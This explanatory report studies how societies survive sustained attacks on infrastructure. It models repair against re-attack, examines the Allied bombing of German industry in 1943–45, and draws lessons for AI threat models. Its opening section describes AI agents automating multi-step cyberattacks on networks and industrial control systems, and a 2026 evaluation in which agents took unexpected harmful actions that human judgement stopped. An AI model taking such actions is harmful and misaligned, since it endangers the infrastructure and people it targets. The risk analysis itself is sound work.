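# How societies withstand sustained attacks on infrastructure, and what this means for AI threat models

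## How attack and repair compete, and what an adaptive automated attacker is

Infrastructure means the systems that supply a society with electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications. A sustained attack is repeated attack on the same systems over months or years, so that damage and repair go on at the same time. The Allied bombing of Germany and Japan in the Second World War was a sustained attack, and so is Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid, which began in 2022. Societies under such attack have usually kept working longer than the attacker expected. How long they kept working depended mostly on how fast people could repair the damage and what they could use instead.

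This subject now matters for AI safety because AI agents, programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps, can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. No country has yet lived through a long attack run by such agents, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) points out that forecasts about advanced AI have little or no data on past shocks to draw on. Risk analysts therefore look to bombing campaigns, grid sabotage and blackouts, which provide the closest evidence on how long repairs take, what people find to replace a lost supply, and when both repair and replacement fail.

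### What sets infrastructure apart from other targets

A bottleneck is an input or service that many activities need and that nobody can replace quickly. Power, fuel and transport systems contain many of them. Bombing a large substation, for example, cuts off electricity to waterworks, hospitals, railways and factories, whereas bombing a furniture factory reduces the supply of furniture.

Infrastructure is also networked, which helps the defender as long as power can flow around a broken line or a train can take another track. But diverted power adds load to the remaining lines, and if protective switches then disconnect those lines in turn, the outage spreads in a cascading failure. In a common-mode failure, many units fail together because they share a component, a piece of software or a supplier, whether or not they are connected. Common-mode failure matters most for attacks through computers,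 since a flaw in a widely sold controller is present at every site that uses it.

Repair times differ enormously from part to part. An operator can reset a tripped circuit breaker in minutes, but a large power transformer, which changes voltage between sections of a grid, takes far longer to repair or replace. Pereira (2026) gives four reasons in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a presentation for the US Department of Energy: manufacturers build only about 1.3 units per design, so a spare from one site seldom fits another; the largest transformers weigh around 400 tons; the United States has few manufacturers; and many transformers stand in isolated, unprotected places.

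In 2020 an American buyer waited months for a new transformer. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one American factory quoted five years, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. The head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, still cited waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), and ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. These are peacetime waits for new orders, lengthened by demand from data centres and grid expansion. A government under attack can jump the queue, borrow units from abroad or rewire a substation to work without the missing transformer, so the delivery time is closer to an upper limit on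 the repair time than to an estimate of it.

### Absorbing, recovering and adapting

Writers on infrastructure use "resilience" for several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) covers 91 related terms and groups the abilities under three capacities.

Absorptive capacity limits the loss at the moment of the shock and lets the system keep working. It comes from back-up generators, stockpiles, spare margins and second suppliers. Much of it is slack, meaning unused capacity, stocks and labour that people can draw on when something is lost. Some of it is substitution, meaning using another material, route, machine or supplier to meet the same need. Restorative capacity brings performance back, and depends on things like repair teams and stocks of spare parts. Adaptive capacity changes the system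 so that the next disruption does less harm, for example through revised emergency plans or components made of tougher material.

When a hospital loses its substation, it absorbs the shock if its diesel generators start. The grid company recovers when it installs a spare transformer, and it adapts if it then builds a wall around the new one or supplies the hospital by a second route. A country can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

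AI risk analysts use slightly different categories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds resistance, which lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock before it comes. Gandhi and colleagues combine absorption and recovery as "coping capacity". Combining them matters little for a single shock. For a sustained attack, it hides an important difference, because a country with full fuel tanks but no spare transformers may cope well for a month and badly for a year.

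Duration also changes how the capacities interact. Mentges and colleagues contrast a pulse disturbance, which is over almost at once, with a press disturbance, whose impact lasts. After a storm, engineers repair the grid first and draw lessons later, before the next storm. Sustained attack gives them no such lull, so they must redesign the grid while they repair it. They also face a "responsive antagonist" (the glossary's term), who acts with a purpose and can change method when the defence improves.

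### The arithmetic of repair and re-attack

Engineers usually draw resilience as a graph of performance over time. In the oldest version, the "resilience triangle", performance drops at once and then recovers, and the area of the triangle measures the loss. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the triangle is too simple to fit all real outages. It is still the best place to start, because a sustained attack produces a series of these triangles.

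Suppose that each hit cuts a facility's output to zero, and that output then rises linearly to its full level over the repair time R. The next hit comes after T days. This re-attack interval, T, is the average time between effective hits (those that do damage) on the same facility.

If T is at least as long as R, the facility regains full output before the next hit. Each hit then costs a triangle with base R and height 1, which is R/2 days of full production. Spread over a cycle of T days, this gives

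average output = 1 − R/(2T).

If T is shorter than R, the facility has climbed only to the fraction T/R when the next hit knocks it down. Its average over the cycle is half that height:

average output = T/(2R).

The two formulas meet at T = R, where output averages 50%. For a facility with a repair time of 10 days they give these results:

| Days between hits (T) | Hits per 30 days | Average output | Loss per hit, in days of full production |
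|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 92% | 5 |
| 30 | 1 | 83% | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 2 | 15 | 10% | 1.8 |

Only the ratio of T to R matters, so halving the repair time helps the defender as much as halving the number of effective hits. Each additional hit reduces output by the same amount until hits come as fast as repairs. Beyond that point, each hit reduces output by less, because it destroys only a partial recovery. Holding this facility at 10% takes fifteen times as many hits as holding it at 83%. This is one reason attackers who stop after a few spectacular raids tend to be disappointed. The classic case of an attacker returning before repairs were complete is the Allied bombing of the Leuna works, a German synthetic-fuel plant, in 1944 and 1945.

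An attacker needs far fewer hits when repairs take longer. Holding output at about 25% takes six effective hits a month if repairs take ten days, but only one every six months if the damaged part takes a year to replace.

The formulas assume evenly spaced hits, but timing also matters. If hits fall at random with the same average interval, output averages (T/R)(1 − e^(−R/T)), which for R = 10 and T = 5 is 43% instead of 25%. Output is higher because some gaps are long enough for a full recovery, while hits that fall close together do little further damage. An attacker who can watch the repairs and choose when to strike therefore gains a good deal without using more weapons. In a related game-theory result, *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure* (2019) finds that the attacker's best time to strike depends on the defender's ability to recover, and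 that striking early is best when the defender will not repair the network. Much of the older work on network attacks left out timing and repair. It considered only what remained after a set of nodes was removed all at once, as *Disaster Management in Scale-Free Networks* notes before turning to "progressive" attacks, which proceed at about the pace of the network's response.

The model leaves out four things that matter in practice. The first is stocks. A waterworks with two days of treated water in its tanks can lose its pumps for one day without customers noticing, provided the tanks refill before the next attack. The second is substitution, because the model describes the output of one plant and not what people receive from all plants together. Both omissions make the formula too pessimistic.

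The other two make it too optimistic. Damage accumulates as engineers patch instead of replacing and spares run out, so R grows from one hit to the next. Repair crews are also limited, so R grows with the number of destroyed sites. *When does a disaster become a systemic event?* (2018) calculates the extreme case for natural disasters, the threshold beyond which restoring destroyed capital takes up an economy's entire productive capacity.

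Recovery is also seldom steady. *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) reports 192 simulated attacks on the pumps of two water networks. Pressure returned to its normal range in 129 of them but eventually stayed there in only 103. In 65 it relapsed at least once, so an official who declares a system repaired at the first normal reading will often be wrong. Lasting recoveries ranged from 10 to 38 out of 48 attacks, depending on the network and the type of attack.

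### Coercion and the removal of capacity

Attackers strike infrastructure for two purposes. One is coercion, which means trying to make a government or population give in, and the other is removal of capacity, which means trying to leave the enemy without fuel, power or transport, whatever anyone there decides. Evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other.

The distinction goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Brute force, Schelling wrote, "will work against weeds or floods as well as against armies". Coercion requires a victim who has something to lose, understands what the attacker wants, and believes that complying will bring relief. The same bombs can serve both purposes. Londoners in 1940 experienced them as pure violence, meant to frighten, while Churchill's government saw them as a cause of inefficiency because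 they disrupted transport and made people late for work.

Attacks on civilian life have a poor record as coercion. *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), by the political scientist Robert Pape, sums up a study of 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to 1991, which found that punishing civilians or the civilian economy rarely, if ever, won concessions. Success came most often from denial, which means convincing the opponent that its military strategy will fail. Pape credits air attacks on armies in the field, combined with pressure from ground forces, far more than attacks on economic centres. *Bombing to Win*, an Air University article criticising Pape's book of the same name, replies that strategic bombing can be effective and that denial is hard to achieve. The two are not far apart on the difficulty of denial, since Pape also holds that even successful coercion seldom saves much time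 or money compared with winning the war outright.

This dispute is about what makes governments yield. It doesn't settle how much electricity or fuel a country lost, or how many people fell ill or died as a result. A society can refuse every demand and still lose most of its power supply. This matters a great deal for AI risk, because Pape's finding is reassuring only if the attacker wants concessions rather than simply to cut off the power.

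### The adaptive automated attacker

An adaptive automated attacker consists of AI agents, directed by people or not, that choose targets, observe results and attack again with little human labour. Human air forces and hacking groups go through the same steps. Five properties show how closely any past attacker resembled an automated one, and each affects whether repair can keep up with attacks.

| Property | What to look for in a case | Effect on the contest with repair |
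|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from choosing a target to an effective hit, and from one hit to the next | Shortens T |
| Number of simultaneous targets | Sites under attack in the same period | Lengthens R once sites compete for crews and spares |
| Learning from results | Whether later attacks drew on earlier ones, and how soon | Raises the share of attempts that succeed, and improves their timing |
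| Cost per attempt | Money, labour and weapons that each attempt uses up | Limits how many attempts the attacker can make, and for how long |
| Susceptibility to deterrence | Whether threats or bargains changed the attacker's conduct | Bears on whether the attack starts, pauses or ends |

Bengio and colleagues found by February 2026 that AI was already increasing the speed and scale of cyberattacks, mainly by accelerating known methods, though they could not tell how much more frequent it had made them. Because software is easy to copy, an operator with enough computing power can also start another hundred agents in an afternoon, while a bomber force needs years to train more crews.

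Learning is harder to measure, but long attacks give some indication, because an agent must use what one step reveals to choose the next. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models dating from August 2024 to February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Industrial control systems are a form of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling brought a similar gain, and the institute saw no plateau. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed an industrial-control simulation in about three attempts out of ten, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity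 Benchmarks*.

Automated attackers may differ most from earlier ones in cost per attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues for cost as the common measure of attacking and defending agents, because a success rate means little without the cost of each success. When AISI tested its own computing environment, one model found a multi-step route to other users' data for under £150. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a run that confirmed 31 weaknesses in a practice network for $112, where a junior human tester would have charged roughly $1,200 to $2,400. The practice network was deliberately weak, and these sums cover gaining access to a computer system, not causing physical damage. The AISI project also still needed experienced engineers to pick out the reports that mattered from the noise that source-code analysis produced.

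Even so, when each attempt takes little money or effort, the attacker can keep trying even if most attempts fail. If one attempt in a hundred does damage, an attacker who makes twenty attempts a day does damage every five days on average. Whether that hurts depends on R, since engineers can undo some digital intrusions in an hour but need much longer to replace a burnt-out transformer.

Whether threats can deter an attack by AI agents depends on who, if anyone, controls them. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use, in which people employ AI to do harm, from loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A government or criminal group that uses AI agents still has territory, money or liberty to lose, so threats can deter it as they deterred earlier attackers, if the victim can identify it. An AI outside human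 control might have nothing to lose. Schelling, writing about drivers who bluff at a crossroads, remarked that the threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". An AI system with goals of its own might value its continued operation or its hardware, but there is no record of anyone successfully deterring such a system.

Some cases fall between the two. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reported that in a UK evaluation in 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models took harmful actions that their testers had not expected. The agents took these actions in pursuit of the task that people had set them. AISI gives agents internet access in such tests and switches off some safety filters. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, human judgement, not an automatic safeguard, prevented the most serious action the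 agents attempted. AISI and the software platform GitHub then removed what the agents had created, so this was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But threatening the testers with punishment would not have prevented the attack, since they had not ordered it.

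## Germany, 1943–45: which industries recovered and which did not

Between 1943 and 1945 British and American bombers attacked Germany's ball-bearing factories, aircraft plants, oil plants, railways and cities, but mostly left its power stations alone. Some industries regained full output within about a year and others never did. The evidence is unusually good because the United States sent investigators in behind its armies to find out what the bombing had achieved.

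### How the Survey gathered its evidence

The investigators belonged to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey), which President Roosevelt set up in autumn 1944 with posts for about 1,150 people. The Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) gives its main conclusions, which draw on some two hundred detailed reports. ibiblio's catalogue, *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports*, lists studies of single factories, shipyards and rail yards as well as reports on whole industries.

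Survey teams inspected several hundred plants and towns, collected production records and government papers, and questioned thousands of Germans. They worked close behind the front, where records soon disappeared, and four of them died there. They had no access to targets in Soviet-held territory. Rebecca Grant, a defence analyst, writes in *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) that the teams would find a factory, round up its production managers, take photographs and go through the accounts. They also spent ten days interrogating Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who gave them the keys to a safe holding his reports to Hitler.

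The men who wanted the US Strategic Bombing Survey had a stake in its findings. Phillip Meilinger, a retired air force pilot and historian, writes in *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) that General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, wanted an impartial basis for planning the post-war air force. Arnold gave the job to Franklin D'Olier, an insurance executive, because he was not an airman. Even so, almost any finding would help one side in the quarrels between airmen and the navy, Americans and British, or bomber and fighter commanders. Meilinger adds that the civilian specialists came from management, not labour, which may have affected what they wrote about workers.

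German witnesses had interests too. Speer had a reputation to protect, and Tooze complains in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Allied interrogators took Speer's story of an "armaments miracle" at face value. The scientist Solly Zuckerman, who led a smaller British survey, had spent part of the war arguing for attacks on German transport. Harrison and Voth point out in *War of attrition* (2025) that he was therefore not a disinterested judge of whether such attacks had worked. Plant records are the hardest of these sources to slant, so findings based on a factory's daily output deserve more trust than judgements about what a different campaign might have done.

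### Ball bearings and aircraft

American planners looked for bottlenecks, and ball bearings seemed an ideal one. War production depended on them, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. On 17 August 1943, according to the Survey, 200 bombers damaged these plants so badly that their September output fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 36 of the bombers. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers because they had flown beyond the range of their fighter escort. The Americans could not sustain such losses, and they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

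During the pause, a German commissioner with unlimited priority over labour and materials began moving production to other sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to take different kinds of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks. Grant notes that Sweden supplied more bearings. By autumn 1944 output had returned to its old level despite further raids, and the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production. Harrison and Voth summarise a 1962 study in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that Germany had more than enough bearings before the raids, so officials could direct those that remained to the most important users.

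According to Meilinger, Speer later thought that ball bearings were a bottleneck and that heavier attacks would have had a major effect on the economy. This need not contradict the Survey, which measured what happened when the attacks paused for four months. A third raid in November would have hit half-repaired plants and shrinking stocks. It is unclear whether it would have stopped tank and aircraft production, since redesign and imports would have continued. The losses suffered in each attempt prevented such a raid.

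The aircraft industry made an even more striking recovery. In 1943 the Allies dropped 5,092 tons of bombs on 14 plants, and the number of Me-109s, the standard German fighter, that the air force formally accepted each month fell from 725 in July to 357 in December. Part of that fall was due to firms moving their workshops and to bad weather that prevented acceptance flights. In the last week of February 1944 the Allies dropped another 3,636 tons, and within weeks they had hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. Yet the air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January, and in 1944 as a whole it accepted 39,807, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the plants had been attacked.

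The Survey attributed this largely to unused capacity and labour. German leaders had planned for a short war and did not mobilise fully when it became long. Many factories ran a single shift throughout the war. Fewer women entered industry than in the First World War, and the average working week stayed shorter than in Britain. Firms that lost machines could therefore switch to idle or underused ones, and there were enough workers to spare some for repairs. After the February raids a special office, the Fighter Staff, took charge of aircraft production. It found unused capacity, cut the number of aircraft types and split production into small units that were hard to hit. It may also have sacrificed quality and spare parts to build more aircraft.

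Some of the slack came from conquest and forced labour. Harrison and Voth report that by 1944 one in five German civilian workers was a foreigner, and occupied France had contributed resources worth about 9% of German output. The Survey's picture of a comfortable civilian economy fits the early war better than the later years, since real consumer spending in 1943 was already about a fifth below its 1939 level. Countries defending themselves today will seldom have reserves of this kind.

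The Survey's teams also found that machines survived better than the buildings around them at Schweinfurt, at the aircraft plants and in most other raids on factories. Blast easily brings down walls and roofs, but a machine tool withstands it better because it is a compact mass of metal. At German chemical plants, investigators found that some compressors behind concrete walls were undamaged even though 500-pound bombs had exploded within a yard or so of them. Photographs of a roofless factory therefore gave a poor idea of how soon it could work again.

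All these aircraft did the German air force little good. From early 1944, American long-range fighters had orders to seek out German fighters as well as protect the bombers. By 1944, 30% of German fighter pilots were dying each month, according to figures that Harrison and Voth take from the historian Phillips O'Brien. Their replacements had too little training to survive. German air generals told the Survey that they had 80 operational planes to oppose the Normandy landings on the first day. The Survey never found out what happened to most of the new fighters, and suggested that some might have existed only on paper. The aircraft factories had recovered, but shortages of trained pilots and, by the summer, fuel now limited the air force.

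### Oil and the Leuna works

Germany made most of its fuel from coal in synthetic plants. Thirteen plants that had been working before 1944 made all its aviation fuel, apart from small amounts from three new ones. The Allies began bombing the synthetic plants on 12 May 1944 and had hit every major one by July. According to *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987), a reprint of the summary report, the plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 tons in September. Aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September.

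Germany responded as it had before, appointing a new commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, and assigning up to 350,000 people to repair the industry, disperse it and move it underground. This time the effort failed, partly because a synthetic oil plant is a huge network of connected pipes, furnaces and pressure vessels that is hard to divide among many small sites. More important, the bombers kept coming back. The Survey recorded a saying among German workers: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again."

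The attacker had also become much stronger between 1943 and 1944, which partly explains the contrast between ball bearings and oil. Ball bearing targets received about 12,000 tons of bombs in all. Oil targets received 208,566 tons in 651 attacks, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*, although only about 15% of the bombs hit what the crews were aiming at. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell* puts the oil campaign at 11% of the American air effort in the theatre. The ball bearing industry might have seemed less resilient if it had been bombed as heavily as oil, and the oil industry might have seemed more resilient if the bombing had paused for four months.

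#### Leuna hit by hit

Leuna, in central Germany, was the largest synthetic plant. It covered 757 acres, employed about 33,000 people and made ammonia and methanol as well as fuel. *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), which appears to be a repost of the Survey's oil report, includes a log of the raids. The table gives the log's main entries, with output as a percentage of normal.

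| Raid | Tons of bombs that exploded in the target area | Output just before | Engineers' forecast of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | 95 | 96% | Restart in 10 days |
| 28 May | 41 | 8% | 70% in 22 days, 100% in 84 |
| 7 July | 31 | 76% | 80% in 14 days |
| 20 July | 87 | 53% | 85% in 27 days |
| 28–29 July | 291 | 35% | 80% in 150 days |
| 24 August | 75 | 0% | 70% in 180 days |
| 7 October | 1 | 0% | 58% in 90 days |
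| 21 November | 54 | 28% | None recorded |
| 12 December | 18 | 0% | 35% in 60 days |
| 14 January 1945 | 260 | 15% | 70% in 270 days |
| 4–5 April | 61 | 20% | 60–70% in 10 months |

The early raids stopped production mainly by cutting pipes and cables. On 12 May bombs broke the steam lines in over 100 places, the water lines in over 50 and the power cables in 100. The plant had 65 gas generators and many compressors working side by side, so losing a few mattered little, but nothing could run without steam, water and power. Workers could mend the breaks with materials at hand, and the investigators described the loss as a "destruction of man-hours rather than equipment". Several thousand men had the plant partly running again ten days after the first raid. They restarted it within two or three days after the raids of 7 and 20 July.

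Recovery slowed sharply after the raids of 28 and 29 July. Those raids broke the water lines in 410 places, damaged 17 turbogenerators and nine boilers, destroyed three more boilers, and put coal conveyors out of use for six to fourteen weeks. They also badly damaged the workshops the repairers relied on, which later raids hit at least three more times. In September repair crews had to divert effort to prepare the plant for winter. Production stopped from late July until 14 October. It then rose slowly to 28% by 20 November, helped by raids that missed, such as the one on 2 November, when only one of the 1,324 tons of bombs dropped exploded in the target area.

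The Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties against Leuna in 22 attacks, about 300 per attack, and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs. Smoke screens hid the plant, 500 to 600 guns defended it at the peak, and in several of the first eight raids more bombs fell on decoy plants than on Leuna. Only one bomb in ten landed inside the works, but output averaged just 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

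#### Fitting the formula

When attacks come faster than repairs can be completed, the repair formula gives average output, as a fraction of normal, as T/(2R), where T is the time between attacks and R is the time needed for full repair. The 22 attacks on Leuna spanned 328 days, so T was about 16 days. The best early evidence for R comes from the 40 days after 28 May, when the air forces turned to supporting the Normandy landings and the plant's output rose from zero to 76% of normal. At that rate, full repair would have taken about 53 days. The formula therefore gives an average output of 16/(2 × 53), or roughly 15% of normal, compared with the recorded 9%.

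The difference arose mainly because the repair time, R, rose above 53 days. Extending the engineers' forecasts in a straight line gives repair times of five months to more than a year after the late-July raids. Those forecasts deserve some trust because in January the engineers expected 18% after 60 days and 25% after 90, and the plant was at 20% when the next raid came after 80 days.

The delay before a plant restarted also mattered. In the formula, output starts rising immediately after a hit, but Leuna was idle for ten days after the first raid and six after the second, and the engineers expected a month's delay after the January raid. Attacks came every 16 days on average, so a week's delay took up much of the time available for recovery.

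The raids were unevenly spaced. Using their real dates but keeping the repair time, R, at 53 days raises the predicted average output to about a third of capacity, because the long gaps would have allowed long spells of production. Including the lengthening repair times as well lowers the prediction to about 13%. Delays before restarting can account for most of the remaining gap between predicted and actual output. About half of Leuna's output during the campaign came in the first eleven weeks, when repairs were still quick.

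R should not be set to 84 days, the engineers' forecast for full recovery after 28 May, even though this gives an almost perfect fit of a little over 9%. The same engineers expected 70% recovery within 22 days, which is inconsistent with a straight-line recovery over 84 days. A single repair time also leaves out the increase in repair times that kept the plant down.

#### What the loss of oil stopped

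From May 1944, Germany used more oil than it produced, and it ran through its stocks in about six months, which delayed the effect on the fighting. The air force cut pilot training again and shortened test runs of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. When the army attacked in the Ardennes in December, it lacked the fuel for the operation and counted on capturing some. In early 1945, Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks on the Vistula that had no fuel to move.

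The raids also did damage that nobody had planned. The synthetic oil plants also made ammonia, so Germany's supply of nitrogen, needed for fertiliser and explosives, fell from about 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. Officials first diverted nitrogen from farming. Once there was none left to divert, munitions factories began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, stopped because its hydrogen came from Leuna. Grant quotes a later interview in which Paul Nitze, one of the Survey's directors, said that the attacks on oil and related chemical plants had been much more successful than their planners expected.

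### Railways, canals and coal

The German railways entered the war with spare track and yard capacity, and scattered raids before September 1944 did not seriously disrupt their traffic. Canals and rivers carried another 21 to 26% of freight. Lorries carried less than 3%, so they could replace little of the lost capacity if trains and barges stopped.

In September and October 1944 the Allies attacked rail yards, bridges, lines and moving trains in force. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 700,000 by the end of October, 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 in early March 1945. After that, the Survey found, the disorder was too great to keep useful statistics. On 23 September bombers cut the two canals that joined the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to the north coast and to central Germany. By mid-October the Rhine was blocked at Cologne, after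 a bomb set off a demolition charge that the Germans had placed on a bridge.

Coal made up about 40% of rail traffic and powered most of the economy. In the Essen railway division, which handled most of the Ruhr's coal, the number of cars supplied for loading fell from 21,400 a day at the start of 1944 to 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945. The railways also ran on coal, so carrying less of it helped to cause a fuel shortage that reduced transport further. They began to confiscate the coal they carried, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March, locomotives in southern Germany stood idle for lack of fuel.

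Dispersing factories had protected fighter production from bombs in spring 1944, but it became a liability when the rail yards came under attack. According to Harrison and Voth, the Germans moved 4,100 factories in the twelve months to November 1944, which took more than 70% of the available building materials. An aircraft firm that had once made parts and assembled them on one site now needed trains at each stage. Parts and semi-finished goods usually travelled in small consignments, which railwaymen had to sort in the yards under attack. This traffic was the first to fail, and by winter fighters were left unfinished.

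Total production held up through November and then fell week by week. The British survey compared 23 heavily bombed railway districts with eight that were not heavily bombed, and found that the whole decline in loadings came from the bombed districts. War production fell a month or two after loadings did. The comparison supports Zuckerman's side of the wartime argument, but it is still good evidence. Its weakness is that bombers did not choose districts at random. The western ones were nearest the advancing armies, and ground fighting must have slowed some of their trains.

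### The spared power stations

Apart from isolated raids, the Allies never targeted the German power system, though planners debated doing so at length. They left it alone partly because they believed the grid was so highly developed that engineers could replace power lost in one area with power from another. Air leaders also thought the stations were too scattered and small, even though American planners had put the power system first on their target list before the bombing began, as Meilinger recounts.

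The Survey concluded that the planners had been wrong. The electricity system had been short of capacity since the start of the war, and secret minutes record German officials' fear that the Allies would discover the shortage. The Survey calculated that destroying five large stations would have removed 8% of generating capacity, destroying 45 almost 40%, and destroying 95 more than half. Generating stations were difficult and slow to repair. The Survey expected serious effects on war production if the Allies had made power a primary target as soon as their bombers could reach it.

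These are strong grounds for calling the grid vulnerable, but no one tested how much effort it would have taken to disable it. The Survey itself found that a single attack never permanently disabled an indispensable industry. If 45 power stations had each needed as many attacks as Leuna, the total would have been almost 1,000, well above the 651 in the whole oil campaign. They would probably have needed fewer, since a broken generator takes longer to replace than a water pipe. Weather and poor accuracy would still have hampered the attacks, as they did in the oil campaign.

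The mistake also shows how little the attackers knew about their results. They began the war with inadequate information on the German economy and had no established system for pooling what different agencies learned. When the *New York Times* reported that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, Hitler ordered officials not to contradict it because he wanted to create that impression. In fact, steel output there fell by about 10% during the 1943 attacks.

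### Morale and work

For *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), the US Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed 3,711 German civilians in June and July 1945. It chose 34 towns and cities where the bombing had ranged from none to almost 50,000 tons. The Survey checked the civilians' answers against captured letters and the secret reports on public mood that local agents had written for Nazi officials.

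Bombing made people defeatist, fearful and apathetic, not more determined as some had expected. By the beginning of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, though military defeats had done more than air raids to persuade them. People tended to blame their own government for starting the air war and failing to stop the raids. But morale did not fall in proportion to the bombing. It differed most between unbombed and lightly bombed towns, and the most heavily bombed towns were no more demoralised than others of their size. The Survey thought that apathy made people easier to control, and that those with the worst morale had often left after the early raids.

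Most people went on working through all this. Output per worker fell only somewhat, although absence rose late in the war. The police punished dissent with growing severity, and in 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. Many of the workers who kept the factories running were foreign forced labourers, who had even less choice. The German case is therefore better evidence of what a police state can demand than of what free citizens would put up with.

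Germans talking to an occupying army weeks after defeat also had reasons to exaggerate their early doubts about victory, although the captured letters and secret reports support their accounts. Harrison and Voth describe a newer study, by Maja Adena, Voth and colleagues, that uses wartime treason trials to date the start of resistance activity. In towns that were raided at least once, resistance activity had a 17.6% chance of starting in a month with bombing and a 7.6% chance in a month without. The study also found that fighter aces shot down fewer planes after a raid on their home towns. The trial data depend on whom the police arrested, and the police may have looked harder for resistance after raids. Even if the figures are accurate, the extra resistance never came close to forcing the government to give in.

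### What later historians changed

Later historians have mostly argued that bombing harmed Germany more than the Survey's production figures suggest. The Survey concluded that British raids on cities before autumn 1944 had no substantial effect on war production, which kept rising. But Tooze argues that the raids on the Ruhr between March and July 1943 stopped this rise.

The British survey's figures, which Harrison and Voth re-examine, support that date. The survey's staff made quarterly estimates of the capacity of German war industry and compared them with actual production. Harrison and Voth divide the results into three periods. The shortfall in production is in index points, where 100 is the monthly level of war production in early 1942, and it excludes capacity Germany lost when it lost territory.

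| Period | Bombs on economic targets, thousand tons per quarter | Of which on transport | Shortfall of war production, index points per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 – March 1943 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| April 1943 – June 1944 | 81 | 27 | 16 |
| July 1944 – March 1945 | 285 | 113 | 123 |

Bombing held back production from spring 1943, as Tooze maintains, but the loss was small compared with later losses. Another British comparison, between 21 heavily bombed towns and 14 largely unbombed ones, found total output 13.7% lower in the bombed towns but war production only 6% lower. The gap in war production also narrowed over time, as officials learned to shift the losses onto civilian industry. Between the second and third periods, the weight of bombs rose three and a half times, while the production shortfall rose almost eightfold. Harrison and Voth conjecture that this reflects the limits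 of adaptation. However, Germany was being defeated on every front at the same time, and excluding lost territory from the figures does not remove all the effects of those defeats.

O'Brien and the historian Richard Overy also count losses from bombing other than damage to factories. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft that Germany built after 1941 were fighters, and from 1942 it deployed more of them in the west and at home than against the Soviet Union. Speer estimated that air defence in 1944 used between a fifth and a half of the output of several kinds of goods, including heavy ammunition and optical equipment. Overy stresses that dispersed factories lost the advantages of large-scale production near their suppliers. O'Brien cites German estimates that dispersal cut the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by as much as half between summer 1943 and early 1944.

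The argument about diverted resources is convincing, since the guns and fighters defending Germany could not also be used in Russia. The estimates of aircraft never built are less reliable, because they come from German officials and firms who could blame the shortfall on bombs, and extra fighters would still have needed pilots and fuel. Even so, a country can maintain its output while repair and defence take up much of its resources. Estimates of how many people did this work vary with what they include. Speer's estimate, cited by Harrison and Voth, was that between 1 and 1.5 million people worked in 1944 on protection against raids or on repairing the damage. The Survey, in figures quoted by Meilinger, counted 2.5 million people clearing rubble, rebuilding and moving factories.

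On transport, the revision is a change of emphasis, since the Survey had already called the attack on railways and canals decisive. Mierzejewski's *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* examines the records of the transport ministry and individual firms in more depth. According to the summary of the book at Powell's, the economy depended on the link between coal and transport, and the collapse came so late because the Allies did not recognise this promptly. The coal figures and the British railway comparison support this account, but they do not show that the same attack would have worked in 1943, when the Allies had far fewer bombers, no bases in France and no control of the air.

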